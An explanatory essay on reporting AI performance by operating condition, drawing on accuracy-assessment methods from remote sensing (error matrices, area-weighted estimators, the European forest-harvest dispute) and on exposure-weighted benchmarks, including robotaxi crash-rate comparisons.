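# Reporting AI performance by operating condition: what accuracy assessment in remote sensing teaches

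## What does a single accuracy figure leave out?

Accuracy assessment compares a system's labels or answers with better ones and reports how often the two agree. In remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from satellite and aircraft images, researchers have applied it to maps since the 1970s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much the same when they run a model on a test and publish the score. Both groups usually lead with a single figure for the whole system, most often an average.

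Systems rarely perform equally well everywhere. A map can be accurate in the desert but poor among small farms, and a language model can be strong in English but weak in Yoruba. Operating conditions are the circumstances of use that can change performance in this way. A single accuracy figure averages over them, and simple arithmetic shows how much information the average hides.

### The arithmetic of an average

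Suppose each case falls under exactly one condition. Overall accuracy A is then a weighted sum:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the accuracy under the first condition, w₁ is the share of cases that fall under it, and so on for all k conditions. The shares add up to 1. Many different sets of accuracies produce the same overall figure A, and A can change when only the shares change.

Take two invented systems that read invoices. Typed invoices make up 90% of the test and handwritten ones the other 10%.

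| | Typed | Handwritten | Overall, 10% handwritten | Overall, 50% handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Second system | 99% | 29% | 92% | 64% |

The second system almost never fails on typed invoices but fails on about seven in ten handwritten ones, yet it scores the same as the first on this test. At a firm that receives as many handwritten invoices as typed ones, the same software would be right only 64% of the time.

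The same identity limits how low accuracy can be in the worst condition. If overall accuracy is 92%, accuracy in a condition that covers half the cases cannot be below 84%, because even a perfect score on the other half would then leave the overall figure short of 92%. In a condition that covers a tenth of cases, accuracy could be as low as 20%. If a condition covers 8% of cases or less, the system could get every one of them wrong. High overall accuracy is therefore fair evidence of how well a system performs in common conditions, but almost no evidence of how it performs in rare ones.

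### How mapmakers check a map

A land cover map begins as satellite imagery, a grid of pixels that each cover a patch of ground, often 10 to 500 metres across. The mapmaker chooses a list of classes. *Accuracy Assessments and Areal Estimates Using Two-Phase Stratified Random Sampling, Cluster Plots* (Czaplewski, 2000) describes a map of several counties with twelve classes, including black spruce, balsam fir, pasture, water and urban land. An analyst then trains a classification algorithm on places whose class is already known, and the algorithm assigns every pixel to one class.

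Checking every pixel would mean mapping the region again by hand, so mapmakers check a sample. Stehman and Czaplewski (1998) divided accuracy assessment into three components that the field still uses. The sampling design is the rule for choosing locations. Good practice calls for a probability sample, in which every pixel in the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The response design is the procedure for giving each chosen location a reference label, either by visiting the place or by studying sharper images of it. The reference label is of higher quality than the map's own label and is the standard the map has to match. The analysis turns the comparisons into estimates of accuracy.

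Whether an accuracy figure is believable depends partly on how the reference labels were made. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) is the current protocol of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), an international coordinating body. It advises that the people who assign reference labels should not know how the map labels the same location, and preferably should not have made the map. It also avoids the phrase "ground truth", because reference labels contain errors too. Validation done this way takes substantial resources. In *Global Land Cover Validation*, the first CEOS guidance on the subject, Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues (2006) counted validation as one of three roughly equal parts of making a global map, alongside data preparation and classification.

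### Reading an error matrix

Suppose a map has two classes, "cleared" for forest lost in the past year and "other" for everything else. An analyst picks 1,000 pixels at random, obtains reference labels for them, and compares these with the map's labels in a table. The numbers are again invented.

| | Reference: cleared | Reference: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: cleared** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
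| **Map: other** | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

This is an error matrix, which machine-learning researchers usually call a confusion matrix. The correctly classified pixels lie on the diagonal. Overall accuracy, called just "accuracy" in machine learning, is their share of all pixels, which here is (30 + 910) / 1,000, or 94%.

User's accuracy comes from reading along a row. Of the 50 pixels mapped as cleared, 30 really are, or 60%. Someone who visits one of those 50 pixels therefore has a 60% chance of finding a clearing. In machine learning this is called precision, and the other 40% are errors of commission. Producer's accuracy comes from reading down a column. Of the 70 pixels where clearing took place, the map shows 30 as cleared, or 43%. Machine-learning researchers call this recall, and the missing 57% are errors of omission.

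So a map with 94% overall accuracy misses more than half of the clearing it was made to detect. A map that labeled every pixel "other" would score 93%. Tyukavina and colleagues say readers are most likely to misread a high overall figure when the class of interest is small and the background is large.

The weighted sum is at work here too. Clearing occupies 7% of the sampled land and everything else 93%, and 0.07 × 43% + 0.93 × 98% comes to about 94%, where 98% is the producer's accuracy of "other". The class that matters most to the user carries a fourteenth of the weight. (The counts can serve as shares of land only because every pixel had the same chance of selection; an analyst who deliberately oversamples the rare class has to weight the counts by area first.)

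Some analysts combine the two class measures into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.50 for clearing in this example. The F1 score gives false alarms and misses equal importance. A ranger with fuel for one trip may care mostly about false alarms, while a government reporting its deforestation may care more about misses. The CEOS protocol therefore calls for both measures in every report, along with the matrix, so that readers can compute what they need.

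Even a full error matrix averages over places. Strahler and colleagues set three priorities for an assessment: an overall figure with confidence limits, then figures for each class, then some measure of how accuracy varies across the map. Their successors caution against relying on a global map for one country when its makers have checked it only as a whole, and advise users to run a standard assessment on their own region first. One of their examples is Dynamic World, a global map updated in near real time, which has low accuracy where many kinds of land cover lie close together.

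### From "it looks good" to a protocol

Mapmakers took decades to arrive at this routine. In the 1970s "only a few brave scientists" asked how good a satellite map was, according to the retrospective *Accuracy assessment and validation of remotely sensed and other spatial information*. The error matrix became a common tool in the 1980s, and by the 1990s most such maps had to meet some minimum standard. *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* (Stehman and Foody) describes a modest early check from 1975, in which people with no experience of radar images tried to identify 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and the researcher reported the proportion they got right. *A Review of Assessing the Accuracy of Classifications of Remotely Sensed Data* (Congalton, 1991) drew the available techniques together around the error matrix, and the statistical framework of sampling,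 response and analysis followed later that decade. The 2006 CEOS document said that overall accuracy "does not tell the whole story" and called any map without proper validation "an untested hypothesis". It also declined to recommend kappa, a once popular statistic that corrects agreement for chance. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013, published in a journal in 2014) extended the guidance to maps of change and asked for confidence intervals on both accuracy and area. Many global maps still appear without a rigorous check, and AI now allows people to make them much faster. The 2025 protocol, which updates the 2006 document, warns of the risk of marketing from an "it looks good" perspective.

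### The same complaint in AI

AI researchers have made a similar criticism of their own field. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation. They added that outsiders can seldom break the scores down, because developers rarely release results for each test item. Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. They point out that its accuracy would rise sharply if it were retested only on light-skinned faces, without any change in what it can do.

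The weights in an AI average are often set by default. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, has a leaderboard that combines them into one score, giving a task about understanding sports as much weight as one about causal reasoning. Equal weighting is a choice, though few readers would notice it. An average can also hide differences in the kinds of errors made. In one comparison that Burnell and colleagues cite, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, but it missed several cancers that all six had found.

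They grant that aggregates are useful for comparing systems quickly, and that breakdowns require someone to annotate every item with the features that might matter. They also acknowledge that small subsets of the data can show patterns by chance, so they want evaluators to name the important features in advance where possible. These problems call for care in designing a breakdown, but they hardly justify publishing only the average.

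Few researchers appear to release results item by item. Burnell and colleagues reported that 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully report their evaluation results. That figure was already five years old, since it came from a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, and it predates today's language models. Nobody seems to have repeated the count across the whole field.

Narrower audits suggest that the problem persists. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 16 sources on whether compressed models, which are shrunk to run more cheaply, perform as well as the originals. None released item-level results for the tasks in question, though three had released them for other tasks. These results would typically take up a few megabytes, and without them outsiders cannot rerun the comparison.

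*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how every benchmark run generates item-level data that evaluators routinely throw away once they have the average. Its archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models is decent evidence that sharing such data is feasible.

The largest recent survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It examined documentation more than item-level release, so its figures cannot replace the 4%, but they do bear on how far anyone can examine what a score is based on. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Labels can also mislead. A score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in that family. The MATH family also has separate parts for algebra, number theory and geometry,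 which differ in difficulty, and a single score for all of them does not show where a model performs poorly.

### How far the comparison holds

A test set, like a map, is a fixed, finite population of units from which an evaluator can draw a sample. Getting good reference answers takes a lot of work in both fields, whether a lawyer is grading a model's memo or an interpreter is labeling a pixel. Errors are also unevenly distributed in both.

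Mapmakers apply a stricter standard that AI evaluators could adopt. Tyukavina and colleagues regard scoring an algorithm on set-aside training data as a test of the model, which is useful for tuning, but do not normally accept it as an assessment of the map. The set-aside data may share the errors of the training data, and often they are not a probability sample of the region. Machine-learning evaluations usually rely on a random split of this kind, as Burnell and colleagues note, but splitting a convenient dataset does not guarantee that the test covers the situations people will meet.

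The comparison between maps and language models is imperfect. A map is finished before anyone checks it, whereas a language model composes a new answer each time, which may differ from the last. Each pixel also has one label from a short list, while many questions put to a language model have no fixed list of answers. Repeated runs and careful grading rules partly address these differences.

The harder difference is that a map has an agreed total and AI use does not. Stehman and Czaplewski begin an assessment by defining the target population, which for a map is a region. Two teams may disagree about what counts as forest and still agree on the region's area, so the weights in the sum are shares of that area. (Area is still only one measure of importance, as the clearing example shows.) For AI use, one evaluator might count requests and another users, hours of work or money at stake, and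 the mix of uses changes whenever the product changes or people learn what it does well. If the handwritten invoices in the earlier example are on average for nine times as much money as the typed ones, they account for half of the money. Provided errors are unrelated to invoice size within each kind, the second system then reads 92% of the invoices correctly, but those invoices account for 64% of the money.

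## How do mapmakers weight accuracy by area?

Mapmakers weight each sampled pixel by the amount of land it represents. The clearing example above needed no weights because every pixel had the same chance of selection. That design works badly for land change because such change is usually rare.

Olofsson and colleagues show the problem and its solution with an invented map of forest change between 2000 and 2010. The map has 10 million pixels, each 30 metres square (0.09 hectares). It shows 200,000 pixels as deforestation, 150,000 as forest gain, 3.2 million as stable forest and 6.45 million as stable non-forest. A simple random sample of 640 pixels would contain only about 13 from the area mapped as deforestation, and the user's accuracy of that class would be estimated from those 13 alone.

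Analysts therefore divide the map into non-overlapping parts, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. They usually use the map's classes as strata, because before sampling they know every pixel's map label but none of the reference labels. In the example, they draw 75 pixels from each of the two change classes, 165 from stable forest and 325 from stable non-forest, to balance precision for the rare classes against precision for the whole map. Deforestation gets 12% of the sample although it covers only 2% of the map. This is still a probability sample, but a pixel's chance of selection depends on its stratum.

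### Why the raw counts mislead

Three analysts then inspect each of the 640 pixels by eye, using Google Earth and Landsat images, and give it a reference label. The table shows the counts, and its last column gives the number of map pixels that each sampled pixel represents.

| Map class | Ref.: deforestation | Ref.: forest gain | Ref.: stable forest | Ref.: stable non-forest | Sampled | Pixels on map | Map pixels per sampled pixel |
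|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 | 200,000 | 2,667 |
| Forest gain | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 | 150,000 | 2,000 |
| Stable forest | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 | 3,200,000 | 19,394 |
| Stable non-forest | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 | 6,450,000 | 19,846 |
| **Total** | 69 | 56 | 175 | 340 | 640 | 10,000,000 | |

In the deforestation column, 69 of the sampled pixels had actually lost their forest, and the map labeled 66 of them correctly. That looks like a producer's accuracy of 96%.

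But the 66 successes all come from the most heavily sampled stratum, where each sampled pixel represents 2,667 pixels, so together they represent 176,000. The three misses come from the two big strata, where each sampled pixel represents more than 19,000, so together they represent about 59,000. The map therefore correctly labels 176,000 of roughly 235,000 deforested pixels, or 75%.

Every stratified sample of this kind risks including too few examples of deforestation that the map missed. The analysts chose extra pixels from places where the map showed deforestation, so the sample contains many pixels where the map correctly identified it. Missed deforestation can only appear in the other strata, where they sampled far fewer pixels per unit of area.

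### The estimator and its standard errors

The standard remedy is to convert each count into an estimated share of the whole map before calculating anything else:

pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

- pᵢⱼ is the estimated share of the total area that the map labels as class i and that really belongs to class j.
- Wᵢ is the share of the map labeled as class i, which the analyst knows exactly.
- nᵢⱼ is the number of sampled pixels with map class i and reference class j.
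- nᵢ is the total number of pixels sampled from map class i.

For deforestation that the map labels correctly, this gives 0.020 × 66/75 = 0.0176, or 1.76% of the map. For the two deforested pixels that turned up in stable non-forest it gives 0.645 × 2/325 = 0.0040. Olofsson and colleagues recommend publishing the error matrix in these shares rather than in counts. With k classes, the accuracy measures follow directly:

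Overall accuracy: O = p₁₁ + p₂₂ + … + pₖₖ

User's accuracy: Uᵢ = pᵢᵢ / Wᵢ

Producer's accuracy: Pⱼ = pⱼⱼ / cⱼ, where cⱼ = p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + … + pₖⱼ

The column total cⱼ is the estimated share of the land that really belongs to class j. In user's accuracy the weight Wᵢ cancels and leaves nᵢᵢ / nᵢ, so an analyst can calculate it from the raw counts. Producer's accuracy combines pixels from different strata, so the raw counts give the wrong answer unless every stratum was sampled at the same rate.

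A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next under the same design. It is the square root of the variance V, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Writing rᵢⱼ for nᵢⱼ / nᵢ, the variances are:

V(O) = Σᵢ Wᵢ² Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1)

V(Uᵢ) = Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1)

V(Pⱼ) = [ Wⱼ² (1 − Pⱼ)² Uⱼ(1 − Uⱼ) / (nⱼ − 1) + Pⱼ² Σᵢ≠ⱼ Wᵢ² rᵢⱼ(1 − rᵢⱼ) / (nᵢ − 1) ] / cⱼ²

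The sum in the last formula covers every map class except j, so it captures the uncertainty about what the map missed. For deforestation, it accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The full results for the example are below. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points for accuracy.

| Class | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy, raw counts | Producer's accuracy, weighted | Area on map (ha) | Area estimated from sample (ha) |
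|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 88% ± 7 | 96% | 75% ± 21 | 18,000 | 21,158 ± 6,158 |
| Forest gain | 73% ± 10 | 98% | 85% ± 23 | 13,500 | 11,686 ± 3,756 |
| Stable forest | 93% ± 4 | 87% | 93% ± 3 | 288,000 | 285,770 ± 15,510 |
| Stable non-forest | 96% ± 2 | 92% | 96% ± 1 | 580,500 | 581,386 ± 16,282 |

Weighting by area lowers producer's accuracy for both rare classes and raises it for both common ones. It also raises overall accuracy, from 92% on the raw counts to 95% ± 2. Overall accuracy can be 95% even though the map misses a quarter of the deforestation, because the missed deforestation covers only 0.6% of the map.

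The interval of ±21 points is wide because it depends on three pixels. One more deforested pixel found in stable non-forest would have lowered the raw figure from 96% to 94%, but the weighted figure from 75% to 69%. For forest gain, where the sample contains only one missed pixel, the interval extends past 100%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when the count is that small. The weighted figure is the right one to report, but its second digit is unreliable.

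These formulas assume that the strata are the map's own classes and that each pixel has one map label and one reference label. They also work for a simple random sample, where Olofsson and colleagues recommend them because they usually give more precise results than the plain counts. An analyst can use one sample to check several maps, including maps that were not used to define the strata. The analyst then has to keep the weights from the original draw and use a more general version of the estimator, because a pixel's weight depends on how it was sampled, whichever map is being tested.

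### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

Many people use a map to find out how much area a class covers. The obvious method is to count the pixels in the class and multiply by the area of one pixel. In the example, this gives 18,000 hectares of deforestation, while the estimate from the sample is 21,158 hectares.

The difference comes from the map's two kinds of error. Of the 200,000 pixels mapped as deforestation, an estimated 24,000 are false alarms. Elsewhere the map missed about 59,000. Taking away the false alarms and adding the misses brings the total to 235,086 pixels, or 21,158 hectares. The pixel count would be right only if the two errors happened to cancel. A little algebra on the definitions above turns this into a rule:

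mapped area / true area = producer's accuracy / user's accuracy

For deforestation the ratio is 75/88, and the map shows too little. For forest gain it is 85/73, and the map shows too much.

A pixel count covers the whole map, so it has no sampling error, but it does have systematic error, which counting more pixels does not reduce. The estimate from a sample of 640 pixels is unbiased if the reference labels are correct, and its interval shows how far off it may be. Here the interval is wide, from 15,000 to 27,316 hectares, and includes the map's 18,000, so the sample does not prove that the map understates deforestation. With a small sample, the pixel count could even be nearer the truth, though no one could know that from the pixel count alone.

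The 2025 CEOS protocol therefore tells mapmakers to estimate area from the reference sample, not by counting pixels. This adds little work because the same sample is used to assess accuracy. Tyukavina and colleagues also want to retire the common names "error-adjusted" and "bias-adjusted" for such estimates, because they suggest a corrected version of the map's own figure. The estimate is based on the reference labels, and an analyst could make one without a map, but using a map makes it more precise. In one study they cite, analysts labeled sample blocks from detailed images. Adding a coarser map of the whole region reduced the standard error for tree cover loss in Peru from 9.1% to 5.1%.

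They warn against relying instead on the uncertainty scores that classification algorithms often produce, which are based on how far repeated runs of the model agree. These scores show how well the model reproduces its training data, so they are weak evidence about conditions on the ground.

Mapmakers still calculate areas by counting pixels partly because reference samples are hard to obtain. *Nationwide annual agricultural land-use maps of Germany from 1990 to 2023* acknowledges that pixel counts are biased, but compares areas based on them with official statistics because the mapmakers had no yearly reference samples for calculating unbiased areas.

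### When a change in the map looked like a change in the forest

Comparing pixel counts from two periods can also mislead. If producer's accuracy rises from one period to the next while user's accuracy holds steady, the count of pixels mapped as felled rises too, even if loggers fell the same area each year. More false alarms also raise the count. A long argument over this problem in European forestry began in 2020.

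That year, in *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that the area of forest harvested in 26 European Union countries was 49% higher in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and the loss of biomass 69% higher. Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the increase. The team used Global Forest Change, a worldwide map of yearly tree cover loss made from Landsat images. They counted the pixels of loss, removed fires and major windstorms, and treated the rest as harvest. They thought growing demand for wood was the most likely cause and warned that harvesting at this rate might hamper the EU's climate plans. They acknowledged that the map might be biased and found it less uncertain in 2017 than in 2012, but they judged the result reliable.

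*Concerns about reported harvests in European forests* (Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues, 2021) called the jump largely an artefact. Palahí's team wrote that the map's detection methods had improved from 2013 on, with a major enhancement in 2015. Ceccherini's team had checked for false alarms but not for missed losses, and a felling that the older method missed could appear later under the wrong year. The same map showed similar jumps after 2015 in temperate forests in Asia and North America. According to timber statistics, Europe's harvest rose by about 6%. Peter Potapov, one of Palahí's co-authors, had first-hand experience of the algorithms behind the map. In a separate comment, *Quantifying forest change in the European Union*, Wernick, Ciais and colleagues (2021) objected to inferring a long-term trend from a short spike.

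The original team, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2021), answered in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* with a stratified sample of the kind described above. Interpreters examined 1,846 points mapped as loss in Sweden and Finland and 3,491 mapped as stable forest. They counted a pixel as harvested only if it had lost more than half its tree cover, which restricts the estimate to clear-cuts. The yearly areas below are the team's totals divided by the length of each period.

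| Sweden and Finland | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per year, pixel count (ha) | 381,000 | 587,000 | +54% |
| Loss per year, from sample (ha) | 387,000 | 523,000 | +35% ± 16 |
| Producer's accuracy of loss | 83% | 84% | |
| User's accuracy of loss | 84% | 75% | |
| Overall accuracy | 98.7% | 98.8% | |

Overall accuracy was about the same in both periods, but by this estimate the pixel count went from about 1% too low to 12% too high. The user's accuracy of loss fell by nine percentage points because the map was detecting more thinning, in which loggers remove only some of the trees. Among the sampled points mapped as loss, the share that had lost less than half their tree cover grew from 16% to 25%. The team conceded that the map's inconsistency had affected the size of their result and attributed about a third of the increase in the pixel count to it, but they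 maintained that clear-cutting had risen.

Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, in *Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (2022), disputed even the reduced figure. They compared the map with more than 120,000 field observations from the national forest inventories of Finland and Sweden, whose crews return to the same plots every few years and record any felling. They found that the map's ability to detect harvests rose abruptly after 2015. The detected area of final felling stayed fairly stable, while the detected area of thinning grew considerably. Once they corrected for the better detection, the abrupt increase in harvested area disappeared. They calculated that the original increases, which they give as 54% for Finland and 36% for Sweden, were overestimates of 188% and 851%. Taken literally, that leaves increases of about 19% and 4%. (The two country figures must have a slightly different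 basis from the 54% for both countries together in the table.) They did not offer the corrected figures as estimates of the true harvest, because the figures still included thinning and false alarms.

The two sides disagree about whether producer's accuracy barely changed or rose sharply. Dating errors may explain some of the gap. Ceccherini's interpreters identified each felling on aerial photographs but used Landsat data to date it. Breidenbach's team argued that this would place some older fellings in the later period, and that nobody should use Landsat to check a map made from Landsat. If they are right, the interval of ±16 points understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for sampling error but not for wrong dates in the reference labels.

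Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2022), in *Potentials and limitations of NFIs and remote sensing*, replied that the map's algorithm had changed after 2015, not the Landsat images, so the dating was sound. They also criticized the inventory evidence. Harvesting affects only 1–2% of the forest each year and the inventories do not sample it more heavily, so few plots record any. The inventory's harvest year matched the map's on only 35% of the relevant plots in Finland and 20% in Sweden. Where both sources gave a year, Breidenbach's team had used the map's, which introduces some circularity. In a further response, Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues countered that stratifying makes a sample more efficient but is not required, that their sample was large enough without it, and that using the map's dates could only have biased the results in the map's favor. They also quoted the map producers'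 warning, published with the data, that images from the newer Landsat 8 satellite might make the map's yearly figures inconsistent.

The inventory evidence seems stronger on the main point, because field crews recorded the fellings without relying on satellites, and the modest rise in timber statistics fits the inventory better than it fits a 50% increase. Clear-cutting may still have increased by a smaller amount. Neither team now defends the pixel count. Ceccherini and colleagues agree that important decisions should not rest on pixel counts, and suggest using the map to define strata for a sample instead.

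## What should the weights be when the system is not a map?

A mapmaker knows how much land each stratum covers before drawing a sample. The developer of a language model has no equivalent figure, but a benchmark average still has weights. If every question counts equally, a subject with 300 questions counts three times as much as one with 100, so the test's writers set the weights by choosing how many questions to write. Averaging over tasks, as BIG-bench's leaderboard does, gives every task the same weight, regardless of how often people need it.

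The alternative is to weight each condition by its share of real use, called its exposure weight. Suppose an AI agent's success rate depends on how long a task would take a person, and two users give it different mixes of short and long tasks.

| | Under 10 min | 10 min to 1 h | 1 to 4 h | Over 4 h | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 95% | 90% | 70% | 40% | |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 74% |
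| First user's tasks | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 91% |
| Second user's tasks | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 65% |

An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks of every length would have a higher equal-weight average than this one and would serve the second user better, but it would serve the first user much worse.

### Reweighting a benchmark for its users

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economist's account of systems that do well on one task and badly on a similar one, calls for a deployment-weighted score:

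S = ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ωₖsₖ

This is the same weighted sum as for overall accuracy, with each domain's score s weighted by its share of actual use, ω. The shares would come from usage logs, telemetry (data that software sends back about how people use it) or other records of what people ask. The scores and shares have to use the same categories, so someone must sort real requests into the benchmark's domains. That may be the hardest part, because much of what people ask an office assistant to do would fit none of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

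No single set of weights suits everyone, so Gans suggests publishing a score for each of a few typical settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type their own prompts and vote on the answers, comes closer to real use than a fixed test, but its weights depend on what its visitors choose to ask.

Gans would report at least one measure of spread alongside the mean. The options include the score of the domain at the 10th percentile, the scores of the worst few domains, and the coefficient of variation of the error rates, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The agent above has error rates of 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Their mean is 26% and their standard deviation is 22 percentage points, which gives a coefficient of 0.82. The coefficient would be zero if the agent failed equally often at every length.

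Gans expects unweighted averages to overstate the performance of AI systems, and uses a bridge to explain why. If the bridge's spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. In the same way, a benchmark that tests each region of knowledge once gives too little weight to the large, sparse regions, where a model has to guess between known points that are far apart. In the basic version of Gans's model, users encounter twice the error that such a benchmark would measure.

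This result assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly over the space, so that the biggest gaps attract the most use. Real use could easily be concentrated where the gaps are small, because developers have good reason to work hardest on what people ask for most. The plain average would then be too pessimistic, as it is for the first user above. Gans acknowledges that a measure of spread cannot give the size of the discrepancy without further assumptions. We need data on use even to tell whether the plain average is too high or too low.

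### What driving records can support

Driving is a good example of how exposure weights work because researchers agree on a unit of exposure, the mile, and automated cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles. Three kinds of US records describe how safely these cars drive.

Until April 2026, California required companies testing automated cars to report every disengagement, when the technology failed or a safety driver had to take over. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Disengagement reports help show what went wrong in one company's testing, but the department describes them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One company may test on quiet suburban streets and another downtown, and a nervous safety driver takes over sooner than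 a relaxed one. The reports also leave out simulation, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

New rules have ended these reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report system failures, cars stranded in traffic lanes, hard braking during tests, and total miles driven. Total miles can serve as a denominator for commercial service as well as testing, but an exposure-weighted comparison also needs those miles broken down by hour, road type or weather, which the total does not provide.

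The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports from these companies since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the reports' purpose as timely notice of real-world crashes. They can alert the agency to a defect, but they cannot show which company's cars are safer. Companies do not have to submit their mileage or fleet size, so NHTSA has not adjusted the counts for exposure. The Assembly's paper lists 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, which mainly reflects where the cars drive.

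Mileage-based studies compare a system's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. They can support a claim about relative risk on the kinds of road they cover. *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of the carmakers, examined the robotaxi company Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the main result as 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. That average does not hold in Texas, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Such studies depend on the company's cooperation because companies must report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. Waymo provides its driverless mileage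 voluntarily.

The largest comparison is Waymo's own. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than Waymo's human benchmark, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death.

### The evaluation contract

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats these records as a warning for AI in general. Companies and regulators collect operating data to monitor a system, and others then use the data to rank systems. The paper proposes that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting any data. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it would need: which capability is being evaluated, what outcome represents it, how much opportunity there was for that outcome, under what conditions, how the data were produced, and what the comparison is.

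The contract guards against several mismatches. A construct mismatch occurs when the event counted measures something other than the capability claimed. Disengagements, for example, partly measure how cautious safety drivers are. An exposure mismatch occurs when the denominator is missing or wrong, as with raw crash counts. A domain mismatch occurs when the claim extends beyond the conditions measured. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so quoting it for freeways in a Minnesota winter would be a mistake.

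Capture mismatches are differences in what gets recorded. Automated-car companies must report any contact that causes damage, while a crash between human drivers usually enters the data only if the police file a report. Teoh's team read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo instead raises the human rate, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If that means dividing by 0.68, it adds 47% to the human injury rate, and without it Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries use no such correction and still show reductions of 82% and 95%, so the finding of a reduction does not depend on the correction.

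Lin and colleagues also raise a governance problem, which is that the operator has the best data but also an interest in the result. They do not want to exclude operators, because often nobody else could do the analysis, so they recommend open methods, outside audits and independent replication. The contract is still a conceptual proposal, and they have not tried it on a new system. Its demands are reasonable, though, and the work on Waymo's benchmark gives some idea of how much effort the exposure part alone can take.

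### Giving human drivers Waymo's routes and hours

Human crash rates vary from place to place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal crashes on surface streets is 8.4 times higher in Memphis than in Boston. Crash rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts in the evening, where and when people crash more. A comparison with the average local driver would therefore be biased against Waymo.

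Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, corrected for this by reweighting the human side:

B = (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + mₖhₖ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

Here h₁ is the human crash rate in the first slice of driving and m₁ is the miles Waymo drove in that slice. The result is the crash rate that human drivers would have if they drove Waymo's mix of miles. For location, the slices were map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. In San Francisco the adjustment raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the benchmark by 14% around Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles.

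San Francisco was the only place where they could find human mileage by time of day.

| Time of day | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Human rate of police-reported crashes (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 AM | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6–9 AM | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 AM–3:30 PM | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30–6:30 PM | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 PM–3 AM | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Using Waymo's shares instead of human drivers' shares raises this benchmark by only 7%. But the last period groups people driving home from dinner with those driving home from bars, and Chen and colleagues note that coarse groupings tend to reduce the effect of an adjustment.

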